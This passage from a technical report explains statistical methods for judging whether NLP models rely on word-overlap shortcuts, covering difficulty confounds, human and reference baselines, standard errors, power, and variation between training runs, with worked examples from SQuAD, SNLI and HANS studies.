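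The two properties go together. These are the counts for the 631 statements that the passage supports, including false statements that the experts corrected:

| Relation to the passage | Statements | One sentence is enough | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 123 | 109 | 89% |
| Paraphrase | 189 | 133 | 70% |
| Inference | 319 | 146 | 46% |

Sorting these statements by overlap would therefore also partly sort them by how many sentences they require. Suppose a model uses no shortcut and gets each step of reading right 97% of the time. It would get 97% of the one-step statements right but only 0.97³, or 91%, of the three-step ones, a gap of nearly 6 points.

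SQuAD has the same mixture. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of its questions and found that 33.3% depended on a synonym, such as "called" in the question and "referred" in the passage. Another 9.1% depended on world knowledge to connect the wording, and 13.6% required several sentences. Synonyms alone may not add much difficulty for adults, though. *piaac2 Proficiency Levels*, a guide from Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning to the OECD's survey of adult skills, places finding information "identical to or synonymous with" the wording of the question at the second-lowest level, without separating the two cases.

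Labelling errors can also lower accuracy more in one group than the other. If 2% of the high-overlap examples and 8% of the low-overlap ones have a wrong reference answer, a perfect model scores 98% on the first group and 92% on the second. Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 6.1% of their sample ambiguous or wrongly answered, but did not split this figure by overlap.

The closest evidence compares ordinary questions with deliberately hard ones. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected 4,340 multiple-choice questions. Half the writers worked normally, and the other half tried to fool a strong model. Two other workers then answered each question, and the researchers called it valid if at least one of them chose the writer's answer. They found 92.0% of the ordinary questions and 88.7% of the hard ones valid, so the hard set contained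 a larger share of doubtful questions.

But doubtful questions explain little of the models' difficulty in that study. On the valid questions, eight models averaged 81.6% on the ordinary set and 67.4% on the hard one, a gap of 14.2 points. On the questions where both checkers chose the writer's answer, the gap was 14.7 points. The same check works for an overlap gap if the benchmark records how far its annotators agreed. However, people also disagree more on hard questions that are correctly labelled, so filtering by agreement removes some of those too.

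### When a correct reader depends on overlap

So far, we have only seen overlap and difficulty occur together. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) goes further and argues that even an ideal reader's answers must depend on overlap. The paper contrasts two features that researchers often call spurious. Replacing a director's name in a film review doesn't change whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore the name. Removing "not" from a sentence often changes the right answer, so no reader can ignore the word, although it never determines the answer alone.

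They express this difference with two probabilities. Let X be a feature of the text, x its value in the example, and y a label. Y(X = x) is the label the example would have if someone set the feature to x and left the rest of the text unchanged.

> probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y, given that X = x and Y = y )
>
> probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(X = x) = y, given that X ≠ x and Y ≠ y )

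PN measures how often changing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both the feature and the label. PS measures how often adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature might occur. The director's name has a low PN and a low PS. The word "not" has a high PN and a low PS for the label "contradiction".

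To show where word overlap belongs, Joshi and colleagues take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", then change one word of the hypothesis at a time. This report adds the word coverage of each version.

| Hypothesis | Word coverage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor | 4/4 = 1.0 | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor | 3/4 = 0.75 | Neutral |
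| The actor liked the doctor | 3/4 = 0.75 | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | 3/4 = 0.75 | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | 4/5 = 0.8 | Entailment |

All four changes lower the overlap, and three also remove the entailment. A random word that fits the sentence is much more likely to change the meaning, as "teacher" and "liked" do, than to keep it, so overlap has a high probability of necessity (PN) for entailment. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is lower because examples with other labels can also have high overlap. For instance, all the words in "The doctor paid the actor" appear in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it.

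One could object that the labels change because the meaning changes, and overlap only happens to fall with it. In the last row, overlap falls but the label stays the same. If the experimenter replaced words only with synonyms, PN would be close to zero. We can therefore conclude from the high PN that a reader must check whether the hypothesis's words correspond to the premise's, but not that the number of identical words matters in itself.

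Even a correct model's answers will vary with overlap. About 96% of the SNLI pairs with full coverage are entailments, so a perfect model would answer "entailment" for about 96% of them and for a much smaller share of the others. It would fail a test that required "entailment" answers to be equally common at high and low overlap. According to Joshi and colleagues, relying on a necessary feature is a fault only when the model ignores other necessary features, such as who paid whom.

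In a table of accuracy by overlap and label, a model that treats overlap as sufficient evidence of entailment has low accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments, like BERT's 13.3% on SNLI. A model that treats a lack of overlap as sufficient evidence of non-entailment has low accuracy on low-overlap entailments. This second pattern is harder to interpret, because a careful reader can also miss an entailment that depends on an unfamiliar synonym.

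For the same reason, an accuracy gap that remains after the training data is balanced doesn't prove that the model still relies on the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues report that balancing the data so that a necessary feature no longer predicts the label doesn't make a model equally accurate with and without that feature. Erasing such a feature from the model's internal representations significantly lowers its accuracy.

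### Putting difficulty into the equation

A perfect reader has no accuracy gap, since it gets everything right. A careful but imperfect one usually has some gap, and that gap is the proper baseline for judging a model. Write d for it, so that d = c_easy − c_hard. With the same reliance r in both subsets, the equation for the gap becomes

> accuracy gap = d + r × (s_easy − s_hard − d)

and therefore

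> r = (accuracy gap − d) / (s_easy − s_hard − d)

Suppose the gap is 12 points and the shortcut gives the right answer on 80% of the easy subset and 30% of the hard one. If the subsets are equally difficult, d is zero and r is 0.12 / 0.50, or 24%. If a careful reader would have a gap d of 5 points, r is 0.07 / 0.45, or about 16%. If d is the full 12 points, r is zero. Each control below either estimates d or is meant to reduce it, and they are listed roughly in order of effort.

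### Comparing the model with people

If a benchmark already stores several people's answers to each question, the human gap takes almost no extra work to measure. SQuAD's validation set contains answers from three annotators. Mikula and colleagues treated the annotators as models, measured each one's Prediction bias against the others' answers, and took the smallest value as the natural difference in difficulty.

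They applied this to all seven of their features, including the overlap scores. Only answer length showed a considerable difference for humans, probably because people find it harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. Most models had a similar bias on answer length, so that bias is weak evidence of shortcuts. On the overlap features, difficulty for humans doesn't seem to explain the models' larger biases.

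The human result is approximate. The two 95% intervals behind each Prediction bias are based on samples of 800 questions. At an accuracy near 80%, each interval extends about 2.8 points either side, so a human gap of up to about 5.5 points counts as zero. The model's gap is reduced by about the same margin, which makes this less of a problem when comparing the two. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose each cut to maximise a model's bias, then measured people at the same cut, which favours a larger gap for the model than for people.

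The control assumes that people and a careful model would find the same examples hard, which is sometimes false. On SQuAD's development set, the F1 of Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model was 72.1% for questions answered by a date and 31.2% for those answered by a verb phrase. Human F1 was 93.9% and 82.4%, respectively. Subtracting the human gap of 11.5 points from the model's 40.9 leaves 29.4 points, but this remainder isn't evidence of a shortcut. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that dates were easier for the model because a passage usually contains few plausible ones and most are a single token.

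The SQuAD paper found that human accuracy stayed level as the grammatical difference between a question and the sentence containing its answer increased. This result is similarly limited as evidence about overlap, because the paper's measure of grammatical difference ignores vocabulary. People can understand a rearranged sentence easily and still have trouble with an unfamiliar synonym.

Other tasks show the same mismatch between human and model difficulty:

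- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, compared how well human graders agreed on an item with how well language models agreed with the graders. The first did not reliably predict the second. Models often failed because of children's spelling or the way they split words into tokens, which need not trouble a human grader.
- In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed the word "loll" 98.3% of the time, although human success on it was 83.4%.
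- In the 2022 study by Sugawara and colleagues, questions about numbers, logic, space and time were more common where models fell far behind people. None of these types was significantly harder than the others for people themselves.

If low-overlap examples include more of these question types, the human gap will underestimate d, and the experimenter will overestimate reliance.

Subtracting the human accuracy gap can also understate the model's reliance on the shortcut, because people may use the same shortcut. Freedle and Kostin, in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, discuss the hypothesis that test takers tend to choose an option that contains more of the passage's words. If the human annotators did this, their gap would partly reflect the shortcut. Careful annotators with enough time are a better reference than people paid to answer quickly. SQuAD's additional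 annotators had a recommended speed of 5 questions in 2 minutes.

### Comparing with a model that cannot have learned the shortcut

Comparing against a reference model that could not have learned the shortcut takes one more evaluation run. If that model has the same accuracy gap between high-overlap and low-overlap examples, the shortcut isn't needed to explain the gap. Unlike people, however, a reference model can have the same blind spots as the model under test.

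The clearest example concerns overlap between training and test data, rather than overlap within an example. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to judge records of programming sessions with an AI assistant, including whether a session was mainly hands-on software engineering. After testing on 200 sessions, they found that 56 overlapped the training records. Half of these were in the training data, and the other half looked identical to a different training session once a program had summarised them.

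The 27-billion-parameter judge was right on 92.9% of the overlapping sessions and 79.2% of the rest. This gap doesn't by itself show that the judge had memorised some answers, because the zero-shot system, a released model with no training on these sessions, also had a gap. So did a handwritten rule that calls a session coding if the assistant touched a file or used an editing tool. The figures for the 56 sessions follow from the published totals, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

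| System | 56 overlapping sessions | Other 144 sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rule | 89.3% | 67.4% | 21.9 points |
| Zero-shot model | 83.9% | 68.1% | 15.9 points |
| Trained judge, 4 billion parameters | 92.9% | 81.9% | 10.9 points |
| Trained judge, 27 billion parameters | 92.9% | 79.2% | 13.7 points |

The rule can't memorise examples, yet it has the largest gap, so the overlapping sessions must be easier. One likely reason is that short, simple sessions are more likely to have identical summaries. If we use the zero-shot gap as d, the larger judge's gap is 2.2 points smaller than we would expect from difficulty alone, so there is no sign of memorisation.

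This subtraction assumes that difficulty lowers every system's accuracy by the same number of points. That assumption is weak when one system is close to 100%, because it has little room to improve on easy examples. An alternative is to compare odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. The larger trained judge's odds are 13 on the overlapping sessions and 3.8 on the others, a ratio of 3.4. The zero-shot model's odds are 5.2 and 2.1, a ratio of 2.5. On this scale, the trained judge has the larger gap. It made only four errors on the 56 overlapping sessions, so neither comparison is precise, but an adjusted result is more convincing if it holds on both scales.

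For overlap within an example, it is harder to find a reference model that certainly lacks the shortcut. Even a model that was not trained on the benchmark may have learned the shortcut elsewhere. Mikula and colleagues found that T0, whose training excluded SQuAD, was even more affected by their seven features than models trained on SQuAD. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted language models without fine-tuning them for the test, and all the models benefited from telltale words in MNLI-style hypotheses. When the researchers removed function words, which include many of those cues, the benefit reversed. That result concerns cues in the hypothesis, not overlap, but it shows that a zero-shot model can still use shortcuts. If the reference model also uses the shortcut being measured, its gap overestimates d and hides the tested model's reliance.

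The reference model should also have roughly the same overall accuracy as the model under test. A model that guesses on both subsets has an accuracy gap of about zero even if one subset is much harder, so using it as the reference would hide the difference in difficulty. The closest match is the same model retrained on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer, like the retrained models in the COPA study, but training another model takes more compute than running an existing one.

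### Matching and regression

The experimenter can try to compare high-overlap and low-overlap questions that are otherwise alike, instead of estimating d. One method is matching, which pairs each low-overlap question with a high-overlap question of the same type, similar length and equal difficulty rating, and drops questions without a partner. Another is regression, which keeps all the questions and models how the odds of a right answer depend on overlap and the other properties together.

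In an invented comparison of 500 high-overlap and 500 low-overlap questions, 400 of the high-overlap questions take one sentence to answer and 100 take several. Of the low-overlap questions, 200 take one and 300 take several.

| Questions | Model, high / low | Model gap | People, high / low | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence needed | 94% / 88% | 6 points | 96% / 95% | 1 point |
| Several needed | 76% / 74% | 2 points | 90% / 88% | 2 points |
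| All, as they are | 90.4% / 79.6% | 10.8 points | 94.8% / 90.8% | 4.0 points |
| All, with the same mix at both ends | 86.8% / 82.4% | 4.4 points | 93.6% / 92.2% | 1.4 points |

The last row weights the gaps by the mix across all 1,000 questions, of which 60% need one sentence and 40% need several. The model's adjusted gap is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points, so 6.4 of the original 10.8 points came from the different mixes. Subtracting the human gap as well leaves 3.0 points. Matching gives a similar model gap of 4.7 points, averaged over 200 pairs of one-sentence questions and 100 pairs of several-sentence questions, but it discards the other 400 questions. A regression would have to let the effect of overlap differ between the two kinds of question. Otherwise, it would give one effect for both and hide that the gap is 6 points for one-sentence questions and 2 for the others.

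The 3.0-point figure is right if questions that need several sentences are simply hard for the model. But the model may do badly on them because it picks the phrase nearest to the question's words, which rarely works when the evidence is spread out. In that case, the shortcut causes many of the errors, and holding the mix of questions fixed removes part of the effect the experimenter wanted to measure. The 6.8 points left after subtracting only the human gap may then be closer to the truth. Reporting both figures is best.

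Some properties are too closely tied to the shortcut to adjust for. Hwang and colleagues define their "word matching" category by whether a statement's content words appear verbatim in the passage. Comparing only statements in the same category would remove most of the variation in overlap, so the accuracy gap would shrink whether or not the model relied on overlap. The distance between the answer and the question's words has the same problem. The number of sentences needed is safer to adjust for, though not perfect, as the invented example shows.

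The difficulty ratings must also not be based on the tested model's errors. Hwang and colleagues tried eight language models as raters, and the best reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 74.8% for the number of sentences needed, compared with 87.0% for human experts. Errors in the ratings leave some of the difference in difficulty between high-overlap and low-overlap examples uncorrected.

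Matching examples on easily measured properties may do very little to control for difficulty. In the 2022 study by Sugawara and colleagues, the difference in accuracy between people and models had a correlation of 0.01 with passage length, 0.02 with average word frequency, and −0.08 with a standard readability grade. Matching on these properties would hardly have changed an accuracy gap on the study's questions, but matching on question type might have.

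Adjustment can only account for what the experimenter measured. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applied the same reweighting to new test sets for SQuAD models. It took each model's F1 at each level of grammatical difference between the question and the answer sentence, then weighted these scores by how common each level was in the new test set. For questions about Reddit text, this predicted an average drop of 1.9 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. The calculation can't identify what caused the other 12.1 points. Likewise, any overlap gap that remains after adjustment may reflect shortcut reliance or a kind of difficulty that nobody rated.

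### Comparing several models on the same subsets

Running several models on identical subsets avoids having to rate the examples. If models A and B find the hard subset equally hard for ordinary reasons, and the shortcut works equally well for both, then

> gap of A − gap of B = (r_A − r_B) × (s_easy − s_hard − d)

Subtracting model B's gap from model A's cancels the separate d term, although d still affects how the result converts to a difference in reliance. If A has a gap of 12 points and B has a gap of 5, A probably relies more on the shortcut, even if neither gap alone proves reliance. If s_easy − s_hard is 0.5 and d is 3 points, the difference in reliance is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.03), or about 15 percentage points.

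Some evidence suggests that models share difficulties that people don't. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.457 between two models' difficulty rankings of the puzzles, higher than any model's correlation with human solvers. The human and model figures used different units, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports using other models as a reference alongside people.

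But comparing two models' gaps cancels out a shared shortcut as well as shared difficulty. If both models rely on word matching for 30% of their answers, the difference between their gaps is zero. This is a realistic worry, because Mikula and colleagues found that every bias of a SQuAD-trained model also appeared in at least one model trained on another dataset. The comparison can rank models by how much they rely on the shortcut, but it can't show that the lowest-ranked model doesn't use it at all.

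The cut can also favour one model. Mikula and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets at the cuts that gave the SQuAD-trained model its largest bias, and they note that the other models might have larger biases at other cuts. Choosing the cut without looking at any model's results avoids this problem. Differences in overall accuracy are harder to avoid, because d is rarely the same for a strong model and a weak one. Models with similar accuracy on high-overlap examples are the most informative to compare, because a difference between them on low-overlap examples can't come from a general difference in ability on the easy questions.

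## Deciding whether a gap is larger than chance, and what a small gap means

A model would almost never score exactly the same on two random halves of a benchmark. So before interpreting a gap between high-overlap and low-overlap examples, we need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### The standard error of a gap

The standard error of a gap depends on the two accuracies, p, and on the number of examples in each subset, n:

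> SE(gap) = √( p_easy × (1 − p_easy) / n_easy + p_hard × (1 − p_hard) / n_hard )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for two models tested on different questions. It also applies to one model tested on two subsets, because the subsets share no examples. With 500 examples in each subset and accuracies of 90% and 80%, the standard error is 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 5.6 to 14.4 points. If the interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

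The formula assumes that the examples are a sample from a larger population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Claims about reliance on overlap are nearly always about the latter, so they need an error bar even if the model gives the same answers every time.

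Shinoda and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.3 after looking at the distribution of overlap in SQuAD. They do not give subset sizes or standard errors, so the estimates below are this report's own. A score on n questions moves in steps of 1/n, so n can be estimated from the reported scores. On the hard test questions, different versions of BERT scored 73.60%, 76.00% and 78.40%, which match 552, 570 and 588 correct answers out of 750. The hard development scores fit a subset of about 480 questions. The two full splits have about 11,000 and 12,000 questions.

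| Model and split | Easy | Hard | Gap | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, development | 80.74% | 72.31% | 8.43 points | 2.1 points | 4.1 |
| BERT-base, test | 73.22% | 70.88% | 2.34 points | 1.7 points | 1.4 |
| BERT-large, development | 87.06% | 78.72% | 8.34 points | 1.9 points | 4.4 |
| BERT-large, test | 79.33% | 77.93% | 1.40 points | 1.6 points | 0.9 |

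Chance is unlikely to explain the development gaps, but it could explain the test gaps. The 95% interval for BERT-base's gap on the test split runs from −1.0 to 5.7 points, so the data are consistent with no gap and with a fairly large one.

The two BERT-base gaps also differ from each other by 6.1 points, or about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. BERT-base scored 80.35% on all the development questions and 73.06% on all the test questions, so the splits differ in other ways too, some of which may affect the gap.

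Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the hard subset, which contains only 4% to 6% of the questions. Adding any number of easy questions to the development split would barely change the standard error of BERT-base's gap.

### Did the generated questions help?

Shinoda and colleagues measured these gaps to see whether adding generated training questions could shrink them. They used four neural question generators, each of which produced between 432,000 and 1.2 million questions. All four tended to copy words from the passage, so their questions overlapped with it even more than SQuAD's did.

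The researchers' alternative was much simpler. In each training question, they replaced every word shared with the passage, except stop words, with a random synonym from the dictionary WordNet. They kept the new question if its overlap had fallen. "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?" Some results were clumsier, such as "How many text file remain classified?" The method produced 70,000 questions.

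The table gives BERT-base's exact match with each addition to the training data.

| Added questions | Dev. easy | Dev. hard | Dev. gap | Test easy | Test hard | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.74 | 72.31 | 8.4 | 73.22 | 70.88 | 2.3 |
| HarvestingQG | 80.06 | 70.25 | 9.8 | 73.15 | 69.28 | 3.9 |
| SemanticQG | 81.70 | 70.45 | 11.3 | 74.39 | 71.68 | 2.7 |
| InfoHCVAE | 81.79 | 72.05 | 9.7 | 73.50 | 73.47 | 0.0 |
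| VQAG | 81.88 | 73.29 | 8.6 | 73.79 | 71.60 | 2.2 |
| Synonym replacement | 80.34 | 73.50 | 6.8 | 73.08 | 73.60 | −0.5 |

On the development split, all four neural generators widened the gap and synonym replacement narrowed it. The pattern is less clear on the test split because InfoHCVAE did nearly as well there as synonym replacement.

The paper describes the 2.72-point rise on the hard test questions as a significant improvement, but it reports no significance test. The rise amounts to about 20 questions out of 750. Both models answered the same questions, so the formula for separate subsets doesn't apply. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard alternative, McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the new model gets right and c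 the number that only the old one does, the improvement in standard errors is

> z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b − c is about 20. If the models differed on 75 questions, z would be 2.3, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If they differed on 150, z would be 1.6, which is not. The published scores don't show how many questions the models differed on.

Synonym replacement also raised the hard score in the other three comparisons, by 1.19 points for BERT-base on the development split, and for BERT-large by 2.65 points on the development split and 0.47 on the test split. A rise in all four comparisons is mild evidence of a real effect. But BERT-large's easy score on the test split fell by 1.39 points, so most of the change in its gap on that split, from 1.40 to −0.46, came from lower accuracy on easy questions.

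### When the simple formula is wrong

The formula treats every question as independent, but in SQuAD several questions share a passage, and a confusing passage can cause several errors at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat passages, rather than questions, as independent. On the reading benchmark DROP, with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a model's accuracy was three times the unclustered one. On RACE-H, with about three per passage, it was only 10% larger.

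For an overlap gap, the calculation takes one number from each passage. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For passage c, compute

> u_c = Σ(score − p_easy) / n_easy − Σ(score − p_hard) / n_hard

where the first sum covers the passage's easy questions and the second its hard ones. The standard error of the gap is then √(Σu_c²). A difficult passage with questions in both subsets lowers both accuracies, so its effects partly cancel.

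The hard subset in Shinoda and colleagues' study is so small that it probably contains few questions from any one passage, which would limit the correction. Even if the standard error doubled, BERT-base's development gap would be about two standard errors from zero.

The usual confidence interval is less reliable for small subsets because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many examples approximately follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates chance error by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short with few questions.

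The problem is worst near 100%. If a model gets all 40 examples in a subset right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 91% to 100%. For a gap, they suggest drawing a few thousand values for each subset from a Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers) distribution, subtracting one subset's values from the other's in pairs, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. This takes about five lines of code.

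**Partial credit.** The p × (1 − p) in the formula is correct only for answers scored as right or wrong. Word-level F1 also gives partial credit, so its scores usually vary less than p × (1 − p) implies, and the formula makes the error bar too wide. Replacing p × (1 − p) with the variance of the individual F1 scores fixes this.

**Answers graded by a model.** A language model that grades answers adds its own errors, which exact-match scoring avoids. These errors depend on the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors ignoring them were 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

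### How many examples a gap needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For equal subsets, the number of examples required in each is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_easy × (1 − p_easy) + p_hard × (1 − p_hard) ] / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The gap is a proportion, so 3 points is 0.03. With the two accuracies averaging 85%, the formula gives these sizes:

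| True gap | Examples needed in each subset |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 800 |
| 3 points | about 2,200 |
| 2 points | about 5,000 |
| 1 point | about 20,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many examples. A benchmark of 1,000 questions can reveal a 10-point accuracy gap between the fifth of its questions with the highest overlap and the fifth with the lowest, but it has little chance of revealing a 3-point gap.

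For unequal subsets, the smallest gap that a test can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. On Shinoda and colleagues' test split, this is 4.8 points for BERT-base, twice the gap they observed.

Low power also makes statistically significant gaps misleading. Suppose the true gap is 3 points and each subset has 200 examples. The standard error is 3.6 points, so a measured gap must reach 7 points in either direction to be significant. About 13% of measured gaps would, and all of those would be more than double the true gap or have the wrong sign. Card and colleagues warn that low power exaggerates published effects when researchers report only their significant results.

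For language models that sample their answers, another way to reduce the error is to average several attempts at each question. This removes some of the variation between attempts, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. It does not change data noise, Wang's term for the error from having a limited set of questions.

Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions and much of the data noise cancels. One model's overlap gap compares different questions, so its data noise does not cancel in this way. Averaging out prediction noise therefore helps more when comparing two models' gaps on the same subsets than when measuring one model's gap.

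### Prediction bias, line by line

Mikula and colleagues build an allowance for chance into their measure. Their algorithm takes a model M, a dataset X, a heuristic h and a threshold T.

1. Run the heuristic on every example. This gives each one a number, such as the count of words between the answer and the nearest question word.
2. Put the examples with a number at or below T in one group and the rest in the other.
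3. Draw 800 examples at random from the first group and compute the model's exact match on them. Do this 100 times to get 100 accuracies.
4. Do the same for the second group.
5. In each list of 100 accuracies, find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.
6. Subtract the upper quantile of the less accurate group from the lower quantile of the more accurate group. If the result is negative, return zero. Otherwise, return the result, which is the Prediction bias.

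Suppose the model gets 90% of one group right and 80% of the other. With samples of 800 from each group, the standard errors are 1.1 and 1.4 points. The lower quantile of the better group is about 87.9%, and the upper quantile of the worse group is about 82.8%. The prediction bias is the difference between these quantiles, about 5 points, although the accuracy gap is 10.

No fixed correction converts one measure into the other, because the width of the intervals depends on the accuracies. These three pairs all have a 10-point gap:

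| Accuracies | Accuracy gap | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 10 points | 6.0 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 5.1 points |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 3.1 points |

A weak model can have a smaller Prediction bias than a strong one with the same gap. Mikula and colleagues advise against ranking features whose Prediction bias values are close.

They interpret the result as a lower bound on the true difference that holds with a probability of 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%. For a threshold fixed in advance, the probability is higher, because both accuracies would have to be off by a large amount in the directions that exaggerate the difference, which is rare. With two groups of about 800 examples and similar accuracies, the probability is over 99%.

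The sample size is 800 regardless of the group's size. In Mikula and colleagues' SQuAD experiments, the less accurate group had between 954 and 5,006 examples for the six features whose sizes they list. The larger groups allow much more precise estimates, but the algorithm makes their intervals as wide as those of the smaller groups. Drawing 800 examples with replacement from a group of 100 would make the interval far too narrow. They guard against this by generally requiring at least 1,600 examples in each group, with an exception when only one threshold is usable.

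One hundred repetitions are also few for estimating a 2.5% quantile, because the estimate depends on only the two or three lowest values. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 80%, rerunning the algorithm on the same predictions would typically change the result by about half a point. Using 10,000 repetitions, as Bowyer and colleagues do for their bootstrap, nearly removes this error and adds almost no computing time.

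### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Mikula and colleagues recommend trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the largest Prediction bias. On SQuAD, they chose the thresholds using BERT-base's results on the validation set, then reported BERT-base's Prediction bias on the same set.

Reporting only the largest gap found across several overlap thresholds biases the result upward, because the largest of many gaps is partly due to chance. Suppose overlap has no effect and an experimenter measures ten independent gaps, each with a standard error of 2 points. The largest will average about 3 points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their examples, so their errors are similar and the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

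Mikula and colleagues describe Prediction bias as a lower bound partly because their search may miss the best threshold. That is a separate error in the opposite direction, and the two errors may not cancel. The wide intervals Mikula and colleagues use offer some protection, especially for the larger groups.

The repair is to hold out half of the data:

1. Divide the benchmark at random into two halves, keeping all questions about a passage in the same half.
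2. Search for the best threshold in the first half.
3. Apply that threshold to the second half and report the gap found there.

Because the threshold was chosen without using the second half, chance errors in that half no longer bias the gap upward. However, the standard error rises by about 40%, because the gap is measured on only half of the examples. Swapping the halves and averaging the two gaps reverses most of this increase. If the two halves lead to very different thresholds, the data probably don't identify a best one.

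Another option is to keep all the data and compare the largest gap with what chance would produce. The experimenter shuffles the overlap scores among the examples, which breaks any link with accuracy, then repeats the whole threshold search. After 1,000 shuffles, the share of shuffles whose largest gap is at least as big as the real one estimates the probability of getting a gap that large by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test on the same principle, comparing two samples from one model to see what result the method gives when there is no true effect.

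Trying several overlap scores causes the same problem as trying several thresholds. If seven independent scores are all unrelated to accuracy, the chance of at least one significant gap is 30%. The held-out half fixes this too, as long as the experimenter chooses the score before looking at that half.

### Variation between training runs

The error bars so far describe one trained model. Many papers make broader claims, such as that BERT relies on overlap or that a new training method reduces this reliance. Those claims also depend on how much the gap would change if someone retrained the model.

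The gap can change a great deal from one training run to another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI itself, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

They then tested the models on HANS. In the category where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words and the right answer is "non-entailment", accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, averaging 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that only swap subject and object, like the doctor and lawyer pair, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. In the matching category where "entailment" is right, every model scored between 93% and 98%.

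A researcher who trained BERT once could therefore have found a gap of about 40 points or about 90 between these two categories, and could not have told from the MNLI score which kind of run it was. Testing on more HANS examples would not have helped, because the trained models really did differ in accuracy.

Reporting the average gap and its spread over several training runs addresses this problem. If the standard deviation is 12 points and each of two training methods is run five times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 7.6 points, so an apparent improvement of 10 points on this category could easily be luck. These figures come from a challenge set, and accuracy on the hard part of an ordinary benchmark may vary less. Even so, pairs of the BERT models gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of MNLI examples, so they disagreed on about one in fourteen despite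 having almost identical scores.

Mikula and colleagues trained each model once and suggest that, since their results already include bootstrapping, this might widen the interval and reduce the measured biases. But the bootstrap only resamples questions, so it can't show whether another training run would have given a larger or smaller bias.

Repeated runs also don't measure the error from sampling questions. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Running them again would give the same scores, but a different 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5 points. A claim about a training method therefore needs both several runs and enough questions. If nobody outside the company can retrain a released language model, the claim should be limited to that model.

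### What a small gap can mean

A small gap has at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model does not rely on the shortcut | Rule out the other four |
| Opposite effects cancel across labels, as they did for BERT on SNLI | Compute the gap within each label |
| The overlap score does not match the shortcut | Repeat with a score closer to the suspected rule |
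| There are too few examples | Look at the confidence interval |
| Accuracy is close to 100% on both subsets | Compare the numbers of errors |

A gap may fail to reach significance only because the test was too weak, yet this result is often used to claim that a model doesn't rely on overlap. An equivalence test is more useful. The experimenter decides in advance how large a gap would matter, say 3 points, and concludes that any gap is negligible only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its bounds before testing. For BERT-base on Shinoda and colleagues' test split, the 90% interval is −0.5 to 5.2 points, so the result neither establishes a gap nor rules out one that matters. If accuracy is near 85% and the true gap is zero, showing that the gap is within 3 points takes about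 2,400 examples in each subset.

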